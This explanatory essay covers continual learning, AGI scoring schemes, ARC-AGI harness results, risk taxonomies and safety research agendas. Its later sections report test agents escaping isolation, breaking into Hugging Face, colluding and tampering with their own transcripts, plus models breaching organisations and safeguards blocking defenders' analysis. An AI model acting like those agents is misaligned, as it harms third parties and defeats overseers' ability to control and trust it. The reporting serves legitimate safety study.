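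Here the penalty preserves task A without hurting performance on the new task, because for any k above zero the combined loss is zero only at w = 1 and v = −2. This depends on knowing that task A needs w but not v. In a network with billions of weights nobody knows this exactly, so methods have to estimate it. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The estimate describes the network near its old weights and becomes less reliable as the weights move away from them.

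Freezing w and training only v would also have solved the example. Many developers do something similar when they leave the main model unchanged and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. But Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent can look stable just because it has stopped updating, in which case it can't learn. It can also look stable because it replays all its past experience or keeps a separate model for each task, but then its storage or computing needs keep growing. The researchers therefore want tests to limit storage and computing, and to check whether old skills help the agent learn new ones.

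Besides forgetting old tasks, a network that trains on many tasks in a row can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept the networks able to learn. Meinert and colleagues mention another failure, the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training moves to a new task and later recovers. A test given only at the end of training would miss this drop, which could be dangerous if, for example, a robot forgot how to brake for ten minutes.

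Most of these methods also leave the larger choices to people. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026), a paper on robot learning, criticises the way designers still choose the type of model, the form of its input and the learning procedure before learning begins. Kriuk's seventh problem, autonomous adaptation, is a broader version of this complaint.

### Continual learning in released models

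Some companies do update released models using data from their users. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released a version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and used the results to train the next version, with about two hours between versions. This is learning in deployment, but on one narrow task with plentiful feedback. All users share the updated model, so it does not learn the specifics of any one programmer's project.

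In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, which lets a language model update its own weights. The model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them. It later answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But as the researchers trained it on more passages, it forgot some of what it had learned, and its performance on the earlier ones declined.

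In October 2026 Meinert and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published evaluation in which a single agent had all ten of their properties. The claim is limited because they accept that existing methods may fully satisfy one or several of the ten, and their standard rules out any agent that someone resets or tells when a new task begins.

### How *A Definition of AGI* arrives at a score

Hendrycks and colleagues divide 100 points equally among ten abilities, and each ability into smaller tests. A grader gives a system tasks of each kind and judges the answers by hand, so two graders can reach different totals. Their scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are:

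| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the 30-point rise comes from reasoning, mathematics, hearing and sight. The score for memory storage stayed at zero. The storage tests resemble ordinary office tasks, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, saying what happened at the end of yesterday's draft, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard agreed that week. Retrieval is a separate ability that covers access to what the model already knows. Both models produce ideas from that knowledge quickly, but they get none of the four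 points for accuracy because they often make things up.

The score of zero depends partly on what counts as memory. A model can answer the question about the address if the morning's conversation is still in its input or if a search program retrieves it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such aids workarounds that hide a weakness. They argue that long inputs require a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over weeks, and that searching a database does not replace memory of one's own experience.

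Users may reasonably want an AI system's memory to be judged with aids such as stored notes, since people keep diaries too and the whole product matters more to them than the network inside it. Notes work well for addresses and preferences but less well for skills, because reading even a full set of notes on the violin doesn't enable someone to play it. A fair test of memory would therefore include a skill that takes practice, and would allow the aids but limit their cost.

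The score of zero may not apply to the models of late 2026. As of August, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### What the average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, memory storage. Its average would be 90 percent, and it could do its job well, but it would have to learn the job again every day. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

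Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the arithmetic mean, since it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He replaces it with a family of means

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p punish weak scores more, and at p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. He then averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24 percent by this measure and GPT-4 gets 7. (He worked from an ordinary average of 58 percent for GPT-5, where the paper now has 57.)

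These results are fragile because they depend on how Fourati handles zero scores. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. If he had chosen one thousandth, the same model would have scored 31 percent. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to justify either choice. The method is more informative when no score is zero. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30 percent would add only three points to the ordinary average, but would raise the geometric mean to about 55 percent.

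Another criticism concerns the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that abilities others depend on should count for more, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that cannot retain anything can't build on its experience. Yet his own example weights, based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give memory storage only 7 percent. With those weights, GPT-5's total would rise to about 64 percent, and the colleague without a memory would score 93 percent. Reynolds offers the weights only as an illustration, but they show how hard it is to fix an average by reweighting it. Human test data are also a poor guide to the weights, because no healthy person has perfect mathematical ability but no memory.

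Reynolds's other proposal seems more useful. Most evaluators test a system once, but he would test it again after a delay. He imagines a model whose reasoning score drops from 70 to 30 percent overnight. The example is odd, because a model with fixed weights should reason about as well the next day, though it would lose anything a user had taught it the day before. Reynolds also has a measure for that loss, which checks whether the model retains what it was taught between sessions without outside help.

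### Generalisation and sample efficiency

A system can perform almost perfectly on familiar cases and fail badly outside them. Suppose a program has to learn the curve y = x² but can only draw straight lines, and all its training examples have x between 0 and 1. The best line, y = x − 1/6, is never off by more than 1/6 within that range, but at x = 3 it gives 2.83 instead of 9. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help. The program needs examples from farther out or the ability to draw curves.

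Kriuk distinguishes several ways the world can depart from the training data. A hospital might buy a new scanner, so the images look different although the diseases are the same. A disease might become more common. The relation between image and diagnosis might change, for example when doctors redefine a condition. Or someone might alter images to cause errors. Only the redefinition makes the old knowledge wrong, so a system that overwrites what it knows whenever its accuracy drops will forget things it still needs.

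Sample efficiency measures how much experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. The initial training of language models is very inefficient by this measure. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, while a child of 13 has heard fewer than 100 million words, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the child has also had years of sight and touch and a brain shaped by evolution, but these would have to substitute for a great deal of text to close the gap.

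Kriuk claims that current systems need several orders of magnitude more experience than people on most tasks. This is plausible for training from scratch but doubtful for a trained model given a new task, since it can pick up the task from a handful of examples in its input. Whether learning from few examples is still an open problem depends on which of these cases one means.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

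The ARC-AGI benchmarks measure the second kind of efficiency. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When the benchmark appeared in March 2025, plain language models scored 0 percent and models that reason before they answer scored in the low single digits. Later that year, GPT-5 scored about 10 percent and its Pro version about 18. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77 percent, and in September OpenAI reportedly put the score of its GPT-6 Astra at 95 percent.

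This rise also undermines some of Fourati's evidence. GPT-5 scored 24 percent on his measure, close to its ARC-AGI-2 results, and he took this as support for the measure. If the two measured the same thing, models that score 95 percent on the puzzles should have lost nearly all their weaknesses, including the one in memory, which the puzzles don't test.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was about 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent in September, depending on the harness.

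A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new picture, carries out the chosen move and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's developer, which keep the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarise a long history.

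| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a smaller effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also support it.

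Models' scores are comparable only within the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes scores from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent against Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large gain. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* has since claimed 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness, but it is an advertisement for that product, so the figure needs outside confirmation. In early December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* described a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

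### What a saturated benchmark settles

Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn from little experience. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Any claim from 2025 that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person now needs to be narrowed or reconciled with this result.

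The evidence on generalisation is weaker. The scored games were not public, but developers know the format well and can train a model on the public games and on any number of imitations. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A company that asks a model to find out why its customers are leaving, for example, gives it neither fixed rules nor a definite goal. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

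The benchmark provides almost no evidence about continual learning. Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, and its notes in the Standard harness lasted for one game. The gain from the Provider Adapter shows that a model with fixed weights can achieve a lot if it keeps a good record of its recent work. But the scores don't measure whether playing ten games makes the eleventh easier, or whether the model could still play the first game a month later. The 2009 roadmap's video-game scenario had the same gap.

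A stricter test would put all the games into one long sequence, limit storage, and bring back old games without warning. Meinert and colleagues propose a similar test in a small simulated world, where the agent has only one lifetime and nobody tells it when its task has changed. They would report each ability separately, so that a good planning score could not make up for a zero in memory.

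## The dangers researchers list, and how they sort them

Researchers who list missing abilities, such as lasting memory, mostly treat each gain as progress. Others list the harm that a more capable system might do, or that people might do with it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, set up a panel on such risks in 2008. The panel was sceptical about the gravest dangers, but two of its members have since co-written a paper in which they call on governments to prepare urgently for one of those dangers.

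### The panel that met at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI, the 25 panelists had to consider how and when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to fears of losing control over them, and judge whether researchers needed guidelines. The organisers promised a report on "the myths and potential realities" of these fears.

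After months of emails and calls, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genes. The chairs chose the place partly for that symbolism. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explained that the biologists had suddenly gained a new power, whereas AI researchers called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

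The panelists doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for this confidence but did not give them, so readers have little to check.

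The panel's requests for research have aged better. Even the subgroup that reviewed the radical outcomes wanted better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of a complex system. Some panelists wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion that distinguished its variants. The subgroup on nearer problems asked for work on privacy, on systems that explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learns, although the chairs knew of no case at the time. Another subgroup discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

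No final report seems to have followed. Horvitz and Selman still called the text interim when a book reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). The chairs' views later changed. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

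### How a systematic review compiles dangers

For their systematic review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020. They looked for journal articles that contained one of five names for AGI, such as "strong AI", and one of nine words related to danger, such as "risk", "accident" or "security".

The search produced 136 records, including 39 duplicates. The reviewers discarded 80 of the remaining 97 after reading titles and abstracts, and another six after reading the full texts, which left 11. They then checked 18 more articles from the bibliographies and kept five, for a total of 16.

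These rules shaped the result. An article that spoke only of "superintelligence" or an "intelligence explosion" could have slipped through unless a bibliography led to it. The reviewers also excluded books, preprints and conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. From the 16 articles they drew six categories of risk:

1. An AGI removes itself from its owners' control.
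2. People give an AGI unsafe goals, or it develops them.
3. Developers build an unsafe AGI, for example in a race to be first.
4. An AGI has poor ethics, morals or values.
5. Laws and risk management are inadequate.
6. An AGI threatens humanity as a whole.

The list mixes causes with failures of prevention and with the size of the harm. If a company in a hurry built an AGI with a bad goal, and the AGI escaped and killed everyone, that event would fit nearly every category. Because the categories overlap, nobody can add them up or compare how often each occurs.

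A literature this small supports only modest conclusions. Of the 16 articles, eight were philosophical discussions, five used models, two examined existing standards or laws, and one surveyed public opinion. Thirteen did not specify what their AGI would do. The articles show which dangers scholars had proposed in journals by 2020, but not how likely any danger is, because there was no AGI to study. McLean and colleagues thought that nobody could forecast an AGI's risks accurately without a description of its tasks and goals.

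Some members of the group later sorted the risks of one imagined system. *When tomorrow comes*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, analyses an AGI that controls uncrewed combat aircraft. The review had found this kind of application missing from the literature. The paper's five categories include poor performance and enfeeblement, a weakening of the people who depend on the machine. Neither is a separate category among the earlier six, which suggests that writers overlook some dangers until they describe a system doing a particular job.

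The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the review as the eighth framework in a large collection of risk lists, where a reader might easily forget that the review is based on only 16 articles.

### Sorting the responses

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published a broader survey in 2015, which McLean and colleagues describe as sorting the proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk into three classes. Societal responses include regulation of AGI research. External constraints restrict what an AGI can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design, such as safe motivations. Fewer than a third of the survey's 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles, so a search limited to such articles would have missed most of the sources.

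Each kind of response has limits, but one can partly make up for another's. Only one of the 16 articles in the later review modelled all three kinds together. In it, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If, for illustration, confinement failed one time in ten and an AGI's goals were unsafe one time in ten, both would happen together one time in a hundred, provided the two failures were independent. But an AGI with unsafe goals might try harder to escape, which would make the true figure higher, so the combined risk can't be calculated from the separate estimates alone.

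### One break-in under two schemes

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort dangers into four kinds by cause in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In misuse, a person directs a system to do harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not realise that its action will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, no one of which is at fault. Sorting dangers by cause helps in choosing a remedy, since checking who has access to a model can prevent some misuse but does not address misalignment.

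The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, groups particular harms, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and lost jobs, under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the same three classes in its overview *AGI*, taken from the report's 2025 edition. These classes partly reflect causes, as Google DeepMind's scheme does, so the contrast with that scheme is clearest in the particular harms.

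A case from July 2026 shows where the two schemes differ. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table applies both schemes to the break-in and to three variations of it.

| Version of the case | Google DeepMind's scheme | International AI Safety Report |
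|---|---|---|
| The agents knew that the target was off limits | Misalignment | Loss of control, a malfunction |
| The agents thought that the target belonged to the test | Mistake | Unreliability or loss of control, both malfunctions |
| A criminal ordered the same break-in | Misuse | Cyberattack, a malicious use |
| Each agent did something minor, and only the combination did harm | Structural risk | No obvious place |

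Google DeepMind's scheme classifies the Hugging Face break-in by what the agents knew, which hardly matters in the other scheme. The International AI Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, but nobody ordered this one, so a count of attacks by malicious people would leave it out.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. That describes what the company wanted, but not what the agents knew. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An agent that believed its actions were allowed would have had little reason to do this, so misalignment is the more likely interpretation for at least some of them. The agents also achieved much of what they did by working together, which gives some support to the structural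 interpretation.

### The list from the US Capitol

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is based on a workshop held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a pause on large AI experiments, paid for the event and helped run it. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars people from revealing who said what, so readers can't trace warnings to individual speakers as they can with the Santa Fe workshop.

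Participants discussed four main dangers:

- AI that speeds up research could help non-experts to make biological weapons.
- The same acceleration could give states and other groups new weapons and stronger cyber operations.
- Early adopters could gain advantages that build on each other, and a rival that fears falling behind might miscalculate.
- Systems that work for long periods with little supervision could pursue harmful aims in ways that are hard to detect or stop.

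The list suits a national security audience, and none of its headings covers jobs or discrimination. Its most useful idea is that these dangers do not depend on AGI arriving at a single moment. Participants wanted officials to watch for particular abilities, such as automating much of AI research or working alone for long periods, rather than high test scores. They also disputed the common picture of a race between states, saying that companies were driving the competition and that the Chinese government cared more about spreading AI through existing industries than about reaching AGI.

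The Federation of American Scientists added policy options that it did not ask the participants to endorse, including independent government testing, incident reporting by developers, and war games. The publication also contains a careless error: its opening page describes a different event, a June 2025 meeting about AI and biology. One of the briefing papers cites the review by McLean and colleagues among its evidence that a growing number of experts warn of catastrophe.

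### The intelligence-explosion paper

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues returned to the intelligence explosion, a danger that the Asilomar panel had doubted. The 22 authors include Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, who both sat on that panel, as well as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Some panelists had wanted this kind of definition in 2009. The paper concentrates on a version that needs only better software, since developers can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

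The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research and their successors do it faster and better. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

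Whether progress speeds up depends on whether this workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this balance with a number, r. In a common version of the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

If r = 1.5, doubling the total research makes software 2¹·⁵, or about 2.8, times as efficient, so the same computers can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in 2/2.8, or about 71 percent, of the time. Each later doubling also takes less time than the one before. If r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r = 0.5, progress slows, because the workforce grows only 1.4 times with each doubling and the next one takes about 41 percent longer.

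Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, progress would reach ten times its present pace in about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models are simplified.

Limited computing power could make this estimate wrong. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If those experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the available data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, but they might if small experiments predict large results well enough. This question is unresolved, and most of the data needed to answer it are inside the companies. Training time could also slow progress. A large training run can last three months or more,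 far longer than the five weeks in which a year's progress is supposed to happen, although developers might keep improving an existing model instead.

Chan and colleagues list three ways an explosion would increase danger. First, society would have less time to adapt, and some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. For example, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Second, humans could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to oversee research, so a misaligned system might corrupt its successors. Third, a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which would weaken the checks that rivals, courts and parliaments place on power.

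Researchers also give reasons why none of these dangers may materialize. Systems might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they become superhuman in general. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even very capable systems, and AI might also speed up safety research.

The list of authors matters because Pachocki and Clark work at companies that are trying to automate this research, though their jobs also give them an interest in how governments respond. The paper's agreement with other lists is not independent evidence, because six of its authors, including Bengio and Hinton, also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the paper as a working paper, so McLean and colleagues' rules would have excluded the paper, along with the workshop report from the Capitol.

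### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

Investigators agree on the outline of the Hugging Face break-in but not on why the AI agents did it. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk examined it for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently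 linked to tests of this kind.

On either account, the agents had a mundane goal. This supports an old argument about advanced AI, that a system can do harm in pursuit of almost any goal if access or resources help it succeed. It also confirms that present systems can escape their owners' control, the first category in McLean and colleagues' review. In an overview whose latest sources date from May 2025, METR wrote that language models did not yet reliably solve professional-level cyber challenges.

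An early warning sign was the first unexpected communication between agents, which OpenAI dates to May, two months before the break-in. The Asilomar panel had asked for ways to verify the range of a system's behaviours, and OpenAI evidently had no reliable way to do this.

Other developers have reported cases too. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) describes break-ins during misconfigured tests. If a model had reason to think the targets were part of the exercise, its behaviour was closer to a mistake than to misalignment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.

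California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public, IBTimes UK reports. In its complaint, the state cites episodes involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. It also describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says that a July incident affected neither customer data nor its commercial services, according to SGGP's Vietnamese article *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

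The count of 80 is less informative than it seems because "loss of control" covers very different events. In the complaint, the term can mean that an agent contacted an outside chatbot. At the Capitol workshop, it meant sustained behaviour that people struggle to interrupt. Chan and colleagues extend it to human extinction. The count also can't be converted into a rate without the number of test runs.

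The Hugging Face case also has limited value as evidence because the developer had asked its agents to find and exploit weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so. If California describes the September episode correctly, it shows that a company can detect a problem without stopping it quickly.

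None of these cases tests whether agents could survive for months outside their operators' computers, or whether a system would keep a harmful goal from one task to the next. They provide no evidence about biological weapons or a seizure of power. They also don't show that AI research is about to accelerate by itself, although the agents' skill at hacking suggests they can manage long technical projects.

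The defenders also faced a problem that the lists scarcely mention. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safeguards in closed language models had stopped the company from using them to analyse the attack, so it had to switch to an open model. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse therefore slowed the response to an attack that no malicious user had ordered.

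### The dispute over present and future harms

Some critics object that warnings about distant catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as unfair decisions about who gets a loan. AAAI (2025) reports a sharper criticism in the ethics and safety chapter of its study on the future of AI research, that companies cynically emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract people from the damage they are causing now. The Asilomar panel had made a milder recommendation, asking for more attention to shorter-term problems.

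Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the 2025 chapter, say it is misleading to divide researchers into an "ethics" group that studies the present and a "safety" group that studies the future. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today, and building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be ethically wrong. Recommendation systems that gradually draw people into conspiracy theories raise both kinds of concern. The two groups have also long worked together against lethal autonomous weapons. Conitzer and Russell question whether companies gain from a story in which their product ends humanity, but concede that a sense of inevitability could prevent an effective response.

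The subjects overlap, but that does not fully answer the objection, because a funder with a fixed budget may still have to choose between a study of biased hiring software and a study of intelligence explosions. The overlap is also greater for some dangers than for others. Since July 2026, better monitoring of agents has been useful both to people who worry about a break-in next month and to people who worry about extinction.

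In a 2025 article, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about existential risks worried more about them, but did not worry less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion after people read a text, so they provide little evidence about how governments or foundations divide their money.

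AI researchers who answered AAAI's survey questions on ethics and safety named misinformation (75 percent) and privacy (59 percent) among the most pressing ethical challenges. About 56 percent wanted the ethics and safety communities to coordinate better, and 58 percent were concerned that AI ethics research lacked resources.

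## The technical safety problems on research agendas

Safety researchers turn some of the dangers on these lists into technical questions, such as how to write an objective that an agent can't satisfy by cheating. Their first agendas dealt with the mathematics of ideal agents, while the recent ones mostly concern language models that companies already sell. Several of the early questions are still on the recent agendas under new names.

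### From ideal agents to released models

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's "agent foundations" agenda in 2014. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when programmers want to correct it. They thought researchers lacked the basic theory needed to answer these questions.

One gap in probability theory is how an agent should bet on facts that it could calculate but hasn't. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains that the theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. An agent that knows the definition of π should therefore be certain of its 50th digit. A real agent that hasn't done the calculation might sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, but the standard theory does not allow this. In 2016,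 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method for assigning such probabilities.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that MIRI's agenda did not directly address AI systems that serve several people with different interests.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They thought that arguments about superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. They described five problems through an office-cleaning robot:

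- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It covers a mess instead of removing it.
- **Scalable oversight.** It must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

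They sorted these problems by where in the design process the mistake occurs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real cases and finds that such frameworks leave out important parts of the cases.

Later lists were broader. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) added attacks by hostile users, the monitoring of deployed systems, and the use of machine learning to defend against wider threats such as cyberattacks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions.

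Governments then began to take part. According to the OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the 2025 Singapore Consensus reflected the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute followed it with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This edition began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other agendas, and was revised after comments from a steering committee and conference participants. Because it draws on those earlier documents, its overlap with them is not independent support for them. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. The new edition adds society's resilience to failures, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

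### The same problems under different names

Everitt and colleagues grouped the problems in earlier agendas into seven clusters, which are the first seven rows of this table. A dash means that a list has no separate item for that problem.

| Problem | MIRI, 2014 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
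| Value specification | Value specification | Side effects, reward hacking | Alignment | Unclear values, unreliable training methods | Specification and validation |
| Reliability | Highly reliable agent design | – | – | – | – |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Error-tolerant design | Mentioned in passing | – | – | Control of highly capable systems |
| Security | – | – | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning | Adversarial robustness |
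| Safe learning | – | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Robustness to rare events | – | Robustness testing |
| Intelligibility | – | – | Monitoring | Unfaithful interpretation tools | Interpretability, readable reasoning |
| Societal consequences | – | – | Systemic safety | Sociotechnical challenges | Societal resilience |
| Supervising work people cannot check | – | Scalable oversight | – | – | Scalable oversight |
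| Models that recognise tests | – | – | – | – | Evaluation awareness |

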